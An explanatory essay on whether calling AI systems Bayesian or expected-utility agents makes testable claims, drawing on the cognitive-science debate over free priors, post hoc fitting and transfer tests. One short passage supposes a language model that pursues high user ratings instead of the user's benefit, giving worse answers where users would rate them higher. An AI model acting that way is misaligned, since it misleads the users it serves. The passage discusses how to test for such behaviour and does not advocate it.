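# When calling an AI system a Bayesian or expected-utility agent makes a testable claim

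## What it means to call a system a Bayesian or expected-utility agent

In decision theory, a rational agent uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs as evidence arrives, and the expected-utility rule to choose the action that best serves its preferences given those beliefs. AI researchers often describe trained neural networks this way, above all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The word "agent" usually implies more than following these two rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses it for an entity, usually a person, that is capable of deliberation and action. Someone who calls a network a Bayesian agent may mean only that its outputs fit the rules, or may mean that something like the rules operates inside it. There can be strong evidence for the first claim without any for the second.

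### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior. The denominator is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the products.

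Suppose it rains on one day in ten, so the prior probability of rain is 0.1. Dark clouds appear in the morning with probability 0.8 if it will rain and 0.2 if it will not. On a morning with dark clouds, the posterior probability of rain is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.08 / 0.26, which is about 0.31. Dark clouds are four times as likely before rain as before dry weather, but rain is still less likely than not because dry days are much more common. On a morning without dark clouds, the same calculation gives about 0.03.

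The prior can matter as much as the quality of the evidence. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives the example of a blood test that detects 99.5% of lung cancers and raises a false alarm in 1% of people without lung cancer. For a 30-year-old whose prior is 0.005, a positive result means a 33% chance of cancer. For a 90-year-old lifetime smoker whose prior is one in three, the same result means a 98% chance. A theorist who may pick the prior after seeing the conclusion can therefore fit a model to a wide range of conclusions, which is why critics charge that Bayesian models of the mind are unfalsifiable.

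### Expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an act a is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by the probability of each state of the world s:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s)

The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. In the umbrella case, suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 and getting wet has a utility of −5. Carrying the umbrella then has an expected utility of −1 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of −5 × P(rain), so carrying it is better whenever P(rain) exceeds 0.2. An agent who has not looked at the sky puts P(rain) at 0.1 and leaves the umbrella behind. An agent who sees dark clouds puts P(rain) at 0.31 and takes the umbrella, because leaving it would have an expected utility of about −1.5.

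This version of the formula assumes that the act has no bearing on the state, just as carrying an umbrella has no bearing on whether it rains. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when that assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the dispute.

Utility here measures preference, not necessarily pleasure or money. Its scale is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no decision. But an observer who knows only how a system ranks outcomes that are certain cannot predict its choices under risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain and three possible outcomes: dry without an umbrella, dry with one, and wet. If their utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher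 expected utility, by 5 to 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is better, by 4.4 to 4.

Real choosers are also inconsistent, and so modellers often replace the strict rule with the softmax rule, which turns expected utilities into probabilities of choice:

P(a) = exp(β EU(a)) / Σ exp(β EU(b))

The sum runs over every available act b, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better acts. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best act. On the cloudy morning, an agent carries the umbrella 63% of the time if β = 1 and 94% of the time if β = 5. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only the product of β and the utilities from choices alone. Language models use the same formula to turn a network's internal scores into probabilities for the next word, but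 this does not make the scores utilities.

### Levels of explanation and rational analysis

The computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register, one of Marr's examples, solves the problem of addition. It may add the rightmost digits first and carry, in decimal or in binary, with gears or with transistors, and a correct total on the receipt is consistent with any of these.

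Most Bayesian theories of the mind sit at the computational level, and many of them follow a method that the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis. As Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, put it, the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment and not from an assumed structure of the mind. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, list its six steps and apply them to forgetting:

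1. Specify the goal. A memory system should make an item available to the extent that its owner is likely to need it.
2. Model the environment. The probability p that someone will need an item depends on its history of use and on the present context. A fact about Iraq is more likely to be useful if the last mention of Iraq was one sentence ago than if it was several days ago.
3. Assume as little as possible about computational limits. Anderson supposed only that memory searches items one after another, at a cost C for each.
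4. Derive the optimal behaviour. If a retrieval brings a gain G, the search should stop once pG falls below C.
5. Compare the result with data. The model has need falling as a power of the time since last use, so memory should fade in the same way. Experiments have found such curves, though critics reply that averaging over people can produce them artificially.
6. Refine the model and repeat.

Step 2 is the weak point, because a theorist could invent whatever environment yields the known forgetting curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges that most of these models lack hard evidence about the environments they assume. For memory there is some evidence, since words recur in *New York Times* headlines in roughly the assumed pattern. Chater and Oaksford describe an experiment that gives stronger evidence, because the experimenters controlled the environment. Participants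 memorised strings of digits and held them for 1 to 16 seconds, and the experimenters varied how often a recall test followed each delay. The forgetting curves shifted to match the new odds of a test, though not exactly.

Even a well-adapted system may behave differently from an optimal one. Chater and Oaksford give the example of a traveller who must visit many towns by a short route. Several routes can be almost as short as the shortest one and still look nothing like it, or like one another. Calculating the best solution may therefore not help us much in working out which good solution a system has found.

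### What training puts into a language model

For people, the goal in step 1 is a guess about evolution and learning. For a language model, engineers write down the training objective, as Ku and colleagues point out. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, the network assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. In a later stage, the model writes answers, and a human rater, a second model trained on human ratings, or an automatic check gives each answer a score, called the reward. The program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Neither stage writes a utility function into the network. The first stage scores how accurately the network predicts text, regardless of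 whether the events described are good or bad. In the later stage, the training program computes the reward outside the network. The adjustment changes the policy, which is the rule that links each situation to a probability for each output, but no step stores a value for each outcome or requires the network to weigh outcomes by their probability.

Training might still produce such machinery if it helps to earn a high score, but one cannot tell from the mathematics whether it has. A common form of the reward stage penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The ideal policy under that objective multiplies the earlier model's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, then rescales the products to sum to one. This formula describes the best possible result of training, and it resembles softmax choice with reward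 in place of utility. An actual run at best approximates that result on the kinds of prompt it includes, and a network could match the formula on those prompts without containing any estimate of reward.

The known objective does support predictions. Ku and colleagues describe one that McCoy and co-workers made without needing to know the network's internal workings. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, on counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which people write less often.

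### Three claims that share one vocabulary

An as-if claim is that a system behaves as a specified rational agent would over a specified range of situations. A rational-analysis claim adds that the system behaves this way because some process shaped it to solve a problem whose best solution predicts that behaviour. A mechanistic claim is that the system internally represents beliefs or utilities and uses them to choose.

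A lookup table with two entries shows how the three claims differ. The table outputs "carry" under dark clouds and "leave" under any other sky. It matches the Bayesian agent with costs of 1 and 5 on every morning in the example, so the as-if claim is true of it. The mechanistic claim is false because the table contains no prior, likelihood or costs. The rational-analysis claim depends on the table's history. If someone filled it in by trial and error, keeping whichever entry had the lower cost over many mornings, the claim is true because the weather and the costs explain the entries. If someone filled it in by tossing coins and happened to get the same entries, the claim is false.

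If a system behaves differently from the agent within the stated range, that counts against an as-if claim. Here, a table that listed "carry" for a clear sky would refute the claim. Many economists who use expected utility to predict people's choices require only this kind of match and don't offer the theory as a model of people's psychology. Bowers and Davis find that researchers they call methodological Bayesians make a similarly modest claim, using the optimal agent as a benchmark.

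A rational-analysis claim fails if the behaviour does not change to suit a changed problem. If the cost of the umbrella rises to 2, the threshold rises to 0.4, above the 0.31 probability that dark clouds justify. Trial and error under the new cost should then change the "carry" entry to "leave". If it reliably does not, the costs did not explain the original entry. Similarly, if McCoy and co-workers' explanation is right, a model trained on text in which 29 is more common than 30 should count to 29 more reliably.

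Mechanistic claims have the strictest requirements. According to Bowers and Davis, a Bayesian algorithm must in some form store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, multiply the two, and do the same for at least some alternative hypotheses. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent has the probabilities and utilities in the expected-utility formula just because its preferences fit that formula. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, contrasts constructivists, who think the pattern of preferences and the conventions for representing it explain these probabilities and utilities, with realists, who think the agent's degrees of belief have some psychological reality of their own and help to cause the preferences. The realist reading needs evidence beyond the preferences because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy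 reports, the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximise expected utility.

Changing a single ingredient can provide such evidence. If the walker moves to a desert where rain has a prior of 0.02, and both the Bayesian agent and the owner of the table know this, the posterior under dark clouds is now about 0.08. The Bayesian immediately starts leaving the umbrella at home, but the table's output is still "carry" until someone rewrites it. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) showed that a process bearing little resemblance to Bayesian calculation can reach near-optimal performance, then proposed tests of this sort, which they called transfer criteria.

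*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of whether people weigh a new kind of evidence as a Bayesian would. Twenty-six people guessed the position of a hidden octopus on a screen from eight scattered dots, and could learn from feedback where each of two kinds of octopus tended to hide. After 900 trials, the experimenters introduced a wider scatter of dots, which a Bayesian would immediately trust less. The participants did not trust it significantly less than the medium scatter they already knew. In a second experiment, participants who were told that the two hiding patterns differed in spread did trust the new dots less, but by a much smaller amount than a Bayesian would.

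A weak response does not rule out Bayesian calculation, because it may reflect a Bayesian calculation on mistaken estimates of the spreads. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, allowed for this by predicting each person's adjustment from that person's own estimates of prior and likelihood. On a scale where 1 is full Bayesian transfer and 0 is none, people who had learned two priors one after the other averaged 0.59, and people who had learned them together averaged 0.46, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither a pure lookup table nor a full Bayesian calculation fits these scores well. Lin and colleagues add that transfer alone cannot identify the algorithm. For a neural network, stronger evidence comes from finding an internal quantity that behaves like a belief, altering it, and checking whether the network's choices change as predicted. If they do not,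 that counts against the mechanistic claim, however well the network's behaviour fits the Bayesian model.

Work on language models shows that some of the three claims can hold for a system when others do not. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) presents a "Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster", a language model that revises a written probability estimate as it gathers evidence. The paper states that the system performs no Bayesian inference in any technical sense, because each update is one run of the network, with no explicit likelihood and no formal posterior. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) applies four increasingly demanding requirements, covering behaviour, representations and computation, to models trained to recommend flights. It concludes that the Bayesian-trained model uses its beliefs causally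 but falls short of being a genuine Bayesian decision maker. A mechanistic claim must also specify which process it concerns. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes the training itself a Bayesian update over the network's weights.

### What "testable" means

A description of a system is testable when, with its parameters fixed, it rules out behaviour that a named rival allows.

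Saying only that a walker maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any choice about carrying an umbrella. A high prior probability of rain or a light umbrella would explain carrying it, and a low prior or a heavy umbrella would explain leaving it. In general, some utility function fits any behaviour. The statement does rule out leaving the umbrella under dark clouds if the prior is fixed at 0.1, the probability of dark clouds at 0.8 with rain and 0.2 without, and the utilities at −1 for carrying the umbrella and −5 for getting wet. These values must come from a source other than the choices they are meant to explain, such as weather records or an earlier phase of the experiment. Under the softmax rule no single choice is impossible, so "rules out" has to mean "makes extremely improbable". With β fixed in advance at 5, the description predicts that the walker will carry the umbrella on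 about 94 of 100 cloudy mornings, so it fails if the walker carries it on only 60. If the modeller may choose β afterwards, a value of about 0.75 fits the 60 exactly.

The choice of rival model matters as much as the choice of parameters. A walker who always carries an umbrella behaves like the expected-utility agent on every cloudy morning, so telling the two apart requires observing a few clear ones. The lookup table matches the agent on clear mornings too, and only a change in climate or cost would distinguish them. Bowers and Davis complain that researchers seldom make such comparisons, even though any system that is merely good at a task will behave much like an optimal one.

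The same requirement applies to claims about a language model's goals. The claim that a model pursues its user's benefit and the claim that it pursues a high rating from the user predict the same answer whenever the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. A test needs a case in which the user would rate the worse answer higher. Whoever makes either claim must also state beforehand what the model believes about that user. Otherwise, someone defending the first claim can always explain a harmful answer as a well-meant mistake.

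## The dispute over free priors and post hoc likelihoods in cognitive science

Weather records can supply the prior in the umbrella example, but nobody can look up the prior that a person's visual system has for the speed of a moving object. Psychologists who build Bayesian models of the mind therefore often have to choose the priors, likelihoods and utility functions themselves. Each of these is a free parameter if the modeller may set it to fit the data. The choice is post hoc if the modeller makes it after seeing the data it is meant to explain. In 2011 a dispute broke out over how many Bayesian models of cognition depend on such choices, and how strongly a good fit supports a model that does. The models were common by then. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis searched the journal *Psychological Review* for "Bayesian" and found 51 articles, 35 of them from 2005 to 2011.

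### The critics' argument

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, used "Bayesian Fundamentalism" as a name for attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to psychological or neural processes. They compared the approach to behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside, and to evolutionary psychology, which also makes use of assumptions about optimality. A year later Bowers and Davis called many Bayesian theories "just so" stories, after Kipling's tales of how animals came by their features. The argument that the two critiques share runs roughly as follows:

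1. If a modeller may freely choose the prior, the likelihood and the utility function, some choice makes any behaviour optimal.
2. Modellers rarely measure these quantities in the world, and often adjust them after seeing the data.
3. Modellers rarely compare their model with a non-Bayesian rival that might fit equally well.
4. A close fit between a Bayesian model and human behaviour is therefore weak evidence that people are optimal, and weaker evidence that their minds carry out Bayesian calculations.

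Critics often assert, without showing why, that unconstrained Bayesian models fit everything. Speekenbrink and Shanks (2011), in *Is everyone Bayes?*, sketched a proof. A small guessing game illustrates the idea. A player guesses three times whether a light will flash red or green, and earns a point for each correct guess. The player guesses green every time and the light is red every time, but under a suitable prior each guess still maximises expected points. One such prior gives weights of 1 to 8 to the eight possible sequences of flashes, in alphabetical order but with red before green, from red-red-red to green-green-green. Before the first flash, the four sequences that start with green have a total weight of 26, against 10 for the others, so green has a probability of 0.72. After one red flash, only the first four sequences remain, and those with green in second place have 7 of the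 remaining 10 units of weight. After two red flashes, green has 2 of the remaining 3.

This prior is strange, but it obeys the laws of probability. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to fix the player's prior by other means, for instance by letting the player watch a few hundred flashes beforehand.

The likelihood gives a modeller the same kind of freedom. For two rival hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. A modeller who knows only that someone ended up at a probability of 0.5 cannot tell whether that person started at 0.1 and met evidence nine times as probable under the hypothesis as under its rival, or started at 0.5 and learnt nothing.

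None of this proves that actual modellers abuse the freedom, and for that the critics rely on particular cases.

### Speed perception and the prior for slow motion

Moving objects seem slower when contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson proposed in 2002 that an optimal observer would have the same illusion, and connected it to drivers' tendency to speed up in fog. As Bowers and Davis describe the model, it assumes that poor viewing conditions make the visual evidence less certain, which widens the likelihood. It also assumes that objects tend to move slowly, so the prior favours low speeds. The prior has more influence on the estimate when the evidence is less certain.

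As an invented example, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees of visual angle per second, and the eye's measurement is 10 degrees per second. If the measurement has a standard error of 2, the posterior peaks at 9.6. If fog raises the error to 6, the peak falls to 7.4.

The explanation depends mostly on the prior, and Weiss and co-workers acknowledged that they had "no direct evidence" for it, either from first principles or from measurement. They showed that it could account for much of the perceptual data. To match the size of the effects as well as their direction, they added a function that converts the stimulus's contrast into perceived contrast. According to Bowers and Davis, they justified this function only by the improved fit.

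Thompson, Brooks and Hammett reported contrary data in 2006. They found that low contrast makes slow motion look slower but often leads people to overestimate faster speeds. Hammett and other colleagues reported similar results in 2007. A prior that always declines with speed can't produce this pattern because it always pulls the estimate down. Stocker and Simoncelli, who had developed a related Bayesian model, answered that if their own data showed such an increase in perceived speed, the model could fit it "with a prior that increases at high speeds". Bowers and Davis object that the only reason to adopt the new prior is to fit those data.

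The algebra supports their objection and also shows its limit. If the likelihood is a bell curve with error σ around a measured speed m, the posterior peaks at the speed v for which

v = m + σ² × (slope of the logarithm of the prior at v)

A modeller who can choose the prior freely can give it whatever slope matches people's errors at each speed, so errors at one level of contrast cannot refute the model. But the prior describes the world and does not depend on contrast. Once the modeller has fitted it at one level of contrast and separately measured σ at another, the formula predicts the direction and size of the errors at the new level. If the lower contrast in fog made the same speed look slightly too slow in light fog but slightly too fast in heavier fog, no smooth prior could fit both errors. The extra function for contrast weakens this test because it lets the modeller adjust σ too.

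Weiss and co-workers applied a single prior, favoring slow motion, to both computer-generated patterns and the view from a moving car. Bowers and Davis point out that an optimal system might well have different priors for an oncoming car and a leaf in the wind, in which case a single prior would be a poor choice.

### Penalty kicks and the players' utilities

The utility function can be as flexible as the prior. In football, goalkeepers block more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet nearly all of them jump before the kick. Kickers score most often when they aim at the upper left or right of the goal, but they usually shoot low. These athletes are highly trained and have a lot of money at stake, so the pattern looks irrational. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued in 2009 that it is optimal if goalkeepers care about more than preventing goals and kickers care about more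 than scoring. A goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal while standing still than while diving, and a kicker may feel worse about missing the net than about a save, for which the goalkeeper gets some of the credit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a goalkeeper saves 30% of kicks by waiting and 15% by jumping early. If conceding a goal has a utility of −1 either way, waiting has an expected utility of −0.70 and jumping −0.85, so waiting is better. Now suppose that conceding while standing still carries an extra disutility d. The expected utility of waiting becomes −0.70 × (1 + d), and jumping is better whenever d exceeds about 0.21. If goalkeepers had waited instead, setting d to zero would have made waiting optimal.

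Bowers and Davis consider the explanation reasonable, since goalkeepers do want to look as if they are trying. They object that the researchers could have judged any behavior by the players optimal. Researchers could fix this by estimating d from something other than penalties, perhaps from how goalkeepers rate their regret over various mistakes, on a scale that can be compared with how bad it is to concede a goal. If d came out at 0.1, the model would predict that goalkeepers wait, and their early jumps would refute it.

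### Frameworks, models and assumptions

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied in 2012 that the charge of unfalsifiability confuses models with frameworks. A model is a set of specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and data can refute it. A framework is a general perspective with a set of tools for building models. Nobody can refute the Bayesian framework directly, and Griffiths and colleagues say the same of germ theory, quantum mechanics and evolution by natural selection. A framework succeeds if its models keep making new predictions that experiments confirm, and fails if they constantly need patching.

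This describes the speed case well. If the later findings are right, they refute the model with a steadily declining prior, and a model whose prior rises at high speeds is a new model in the same framework. But if the new model's builders would have chosen a different prior for different data, its fit gives us no reason to prefer the framework. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis accept that a framework's productivity is what matters, and add that we can judge it only by comparing which models explain more data with fewer assumptions and which make novel predictions.

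It isn't always obvious whether a repair to a model does more than fit the data that prompted it. In a well-known reasoning task, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side ...". Logic requires the A and the 7, but people often pick the 2 and seldom the 7. Oaksford and Chater showed in 1994 that choosing A and 2 gives the most information if As and 2s are rare in the world. Bowers and Davis note that a later analysis of 65 experiments on a related reasoning task fits the same theory only if the corresponding items are common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people treat a rule as a conjecture in the card task and as an assertion in the other task. Unlike the new prior for speed, this repair further predicts that people's choices within a single task should change when the same rule is presented as an assertion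 instead of a conjecture.

Griffiths and colleagues also reject the idea that Bayesian modellers set out to prove people optimal. They argue that optimal behaviour is undefined until someone has specified the problem and the agent's assumptions, so a Bayesian model consists of claims about the problem that people are solving. In a standard example of apparent irrationality, patients accept a treatment more readily when told that 80% survive than when told that 20% die. The psychologist Craig McKenzie argued that this is reasonable if people assume, as they usually can outside the laboratory, that a doctor who mentions survival is recommending the treatment. In the view of Griffiths and colleagues, the substance of this explanation is its claim about what people assume.

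Bowers and Davis doubted that modellers are so modest. They point to the title of the 2002 paper on speed, "Motion illusions as optimal percepts", and to a model of word recognition called the Bayesian reader. Dennis Norris, who built the model and co-wrote the 2012 reply with three others, first based each word's prior probability on its frequency in the language. He later allowed that the age at which people learn a word could also influence the prior. When a brief glimpse of a word sped up later recognition of it, he explained that as a change in the prior too. Later versions changed how the model codes letters, but the claim that readers are near-optimal stayed the same. Bowers and Davis add that a different set of priors and likelihoods may fit just as well, in which case a good fit does not show what people assume. This objection seems to me harder to answer, because if a model's content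 lies in its assumptions, those assumptions need evidence of their own.

The two sides are closer on whether Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Griffiths and colleagues observe that the builder of a neural-network model chooses its architecture, learning procedure, starting state and training examples. Neural-network models of reading often use the logarithm of word frequency simply because it fits the data, while the Bayesian Reader model derives the effect of frequency from the prior. A Bayesian model also forces its builder to state assumptions that other models leave implicit. Bowers and Davis reply that they never claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than their rivals, and that they were answering colleagues who said Bayesian models have fewer. Their original paper did argue that Bayesian models are harder to refute for another reason. A model of the problem and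 its ideal solution usually makes no prediction about reaction times or the effects of brain damage, so such results cannot count against it.

### Measuring the prior separately

Griffiths and colleagues agree that anyone who argues for optimality needs strong constraints on the model's assumptions. They cite a 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum in which students predicted eight everyday quantities. One was the life span of a man whose current age was given as 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96, depending on the group. The researchers took the prior from data on how long people live. For the likelihood, they assumed that one is equally likely to come across a man at any point in his life, so a life of T years gives each age up to T a likelihood of 1/T. The model's prediction was the median of the posterior, the age the man is as likely as not to outlive.

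With the prior fixed, the model makes different predictions for quantities with different distributions. Life spans cluster around a typical value, so the predicted life span should be nearly the same for a man of 18 as for a man of 39, while a man of 96 should be predicted to live a few more years. For some other quantities, such as film takings, the prior falls roughly as a power of the total T, in proportion to T^−γ. The posterior median is then 2^(1/γ) times the amount so far, or about 1.4 times if γ is 2, so the prediction should rise in proportion to that amount. The students' predictions often matched the model's.

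A measured prior deals with the charge of post hoc fitting, but a rival model may still explain the same answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed in 2008 that a simple heuristic fitted the results equally well when each judgement used only two remembered cases. When the judgements of many students are pooled, they can look as if each student knew the whole distribution. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish then ran new experiments in which the Bayesian model did better than this heuristic. Bowers and Davis call the heuristic a straw man, since its inventors never meant it as a plausible theory of how people decide. They had earlier suggested that students know that people live to about 75, give that answer for anyone younger, and add a few years for anyone older. That rule would account for the answers about life spans, but as stated it gives no prediction for a film. A fair comparison would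 need a version that covers all eight quantities.

Many priors have no public record, so researchers have to estimate them from behaviour. One method uses a chain of people, in which each person's answer becomes the next person's evidence. Griffiths and Kalish showed mathematically that if everyone shares a prior and draws answers from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of answers eventually matches that prior, whatever evidence started the chain. Because the method assumes Bayesian inference, the final answers are not evidence that people reason this way. But researchers can use the estimated prior to predict behaviour in a different task, and that prediction can be wrong.

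### Whether the mind carries out the calculation

Bowers and Davis sort Bayesian theorists by how much they claim about mechanism. Extreme Bayesians think psychologists should study only the problem and its solution, because questions about internal processes are intractable. Bowers and Davis consider this view rare. Methodological Bayesians use the optimal solution only as a benchmark. Theoretical Bayesians hold that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian calculations.

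Theoretical Bayesians are therefore committed to the four conditions for a Bayesian algorithm described earlier, from storing priors to weighing alternative hypotheses. Bowers and Davis say that without these commitments, a theory is only the familiar claim that the mind is well adapted. The conditions allow approximations, since few realistic problems permit exact calculation, but they exclude shortcuts that reach similar answers without priors or likelihoods. The two positions also need different tests, because a benchmark must help researchers find better theories, while a claim about mechanism must outperform other claims about mechanism.

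Griffiths and colleagues doubt that anyone is a theoretical Bayesian in this sense. They compare a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics, which explains what a bird's wing must achieve without specifying the bones and muscles. They also describe work by Shi and co-workers on how an ordinary memory process can approximate Bayesian inference. In the umbrella example, suppose someone remembers 100 mornings, 10 of them rainy, and that dark clouds preceded 8 of the rainy days and 18 of the dry ones. On a new cloudy morning, the person recalls the 26 mornings that looked similar and notes that it rained on 8 of them. That proportion, about 0.31, is exactly what Bayes' rule gives, but the person has not stored or multiplied any probabilities. Mathematically, the stock of memories corresponds to the prior and the similarity to the likelihood, but the psychological theory includes only memory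 and similarity.

An earlier exchange had gone much the same way. In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and colleagues denied that Bayesian Fundamentalism existed, and wrote that Bayesian cognitive scientists care deeply about algorithms, representations and their implementation in neural circuits. In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), Jones and Love wrote that some commentators contradicted themselves by maintaining both that all Bayesian models are grounded in mechanism and that the models should be judged only as accounts of the problem and its solution.

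Bowers and Davis also quoted passages that are hard to reconcile with the modest reading. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and two colleagues wrote in 2011 of "pushing Bayesian models down through the algorithmic and implementation levels". Whatever those researchers intended, the example of remembered mornings shows that even a perfect match with Bayes' rule would not settle the theoretical Bayesian's claim.

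### Choosing the tasks and the decision rule

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (a different Davis) published *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* in 2013. One of the two concerns they added was that researchers may report the tasks on which people look optimal and neglect similar tasks on which they do not. For example, people's judgements about whether a tower of blocks will fall fit a model that simulates Newtonian physics with some noise, but people make well-documented mistakes about other simple physical events. Each model of a single task might be sound even if the general claim that people are near-optimal reasoners about physics is false.

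Their other concern was the rule that turns a posterior into a response. A game that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman used to study communication shows how much can depend on it. A listener sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, hears the word "blue", and must work out which object the speaker means. "Circle" would pick out the blue circle uniquely, so a speaker who said "blue" probably meant the blue square. The exact probability depends on how speakers choose their words. Suppose they choose each word in proportion to its informativeness, which is 1 for a word that fits one object and 1/2 for a word that fits two. A speaker who means the blue circle then says "blue" a third of the time, and one who means the blue square says it half the time. If the three objects are equally likely beforehand, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 0.6. If speakers always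 choose the most informative word, the probability is 1. The listener uses Bayes' rule in both cases, and a modeller who picks the speakers' rule after seeing what listeners do has another free parameter.

Goodman and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the criticised models, replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). They treated the models as precise, explicit hypotheses and concluded that the criticisms were worth considering but revealed no systematic problem with probabilistic modelling.

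Rules under which people choose answers in proportion to their probability have a substantive defence. Griffiths and colleagues note that psychologists had used such rules for decades before the recent Bayesian models, and report that the spread of answers in several experiments, including the one on everyday predictions, resembles the posterior itself. This spread is hard to explain with the strict expected-utility rule, under which people with the same posterior and the same payoffs should all give the best answer. Vul and co-workers suggested that people may draw a single sample from the posterior and answer with it, which is sensible when being right is worth little compared with the effort of drawing more samples. This suggestion is testable because it implies that people should draw more samples when the stakes are higher, so their answers should cluster more tightly on the best one.

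Even so, defending the rule in general does not specify it for a particular experiment. Good fits to the tasks that researchers happened to choose, however many there are, also do not answer Marcus and Davis's point about task selection. To answer it, researchers would have to define the range of tasks first and then report results from all of them or from a fair sample.

### Dropping the claim of optimality

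Tauber, Navarro and colleagues, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (2017), distinguished two uses of Bayesian models that the earlier debate had conflated. One is to treat the Bayesian solution as a standard and take a good fit to behaviour as evidence that people are optimal. The other is to use Bayes' rule as a convenient way to write down a psychological theory and estimate people's priors from their behaviour, without claiming that those priors are correct or that people reason well.

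For the question about life spans, the standard approach takes the prior from mortality data, and a mismatch between the model's predictions and people's answers counts as evidence that the answers aren't optimal. In the descriptive approach, researchers infer the prior from the answers. They might find that students expect men to live longer than they really do, and they could report this as a finding about students without claiming that the expectation is rational.

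Giving up the claim of optimality removes the main objection to post hoc priors, since estimating a quantity from data is ordinary scientific practice. But the model still needs testing. If a prior can take any shape and the modeller estimates it from the same answers the model is meant to explain, the model has predicted nothing. Tauber and colleagues therefore combine their approach with formal model comparison, which can penalise a model for being able to fit too many possible results. A prior estimated from half the questions should also predict the answers to the other half, and do so better than a simple curve fitted to the data.

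Under the proposal, a descriptive model that predicts well supports an as-if claim about the beliefs that best summarise someone's behaviour. It does not support the rational-analysis claim that the behaviour exists because it solves a problem well. To support that claim, a theorist would have to show that the estimated prior matches the environment in which the behaviour developed.

### The transfer test

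Maloney and Mamassian's transfer test addresses a weakness in nearly all of these arguments, which is that good performance on a practised task has too many possible explanations. A Bayesian decision-maker can combine familiar priors, evidence and payoffs in new ways, but someone who has learnt by trial and error which response suits each cue must learn again.

An experiment could combine three priors, three levels of noise in the evidence and three sets of payoffs, giving 27 possible conditions. Participants could encounter all nine components in seven conditions, starting from one combination and changing one component at a time. The experimenter would estimate what participants had learnt about each component, write down predictions for the other 20 conditions, and then compare them with participants' first responses there, before any feedback. The free parameters would already be fixed,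 and the rival account, that participants learn by trial and error, makes a different prediction.

Changing the payoffs is a particularly direct test of a utility function. The goalkeeper in the earlier example saves 30% of kicks by waiting and 15% by jumping. Suppose an independent measurement has shown that the embarrassment of conceding while standing still lowers utility by an additional 0.3. In an ordinary match, waiting has an expected utility of −0.91 and jumping −0.85, so the goalkeeper jumps. If a bonus for clean sheets then doubles the utility lost by conceding a goal but leaves the embarrassment unchanged, waiting has an expected utility of −1.61 and jumping −1.70. A goalkeeper who maximizes expected utility should therefore start to wait, while one who jumps out of habit will keep jumping, at least for a while.

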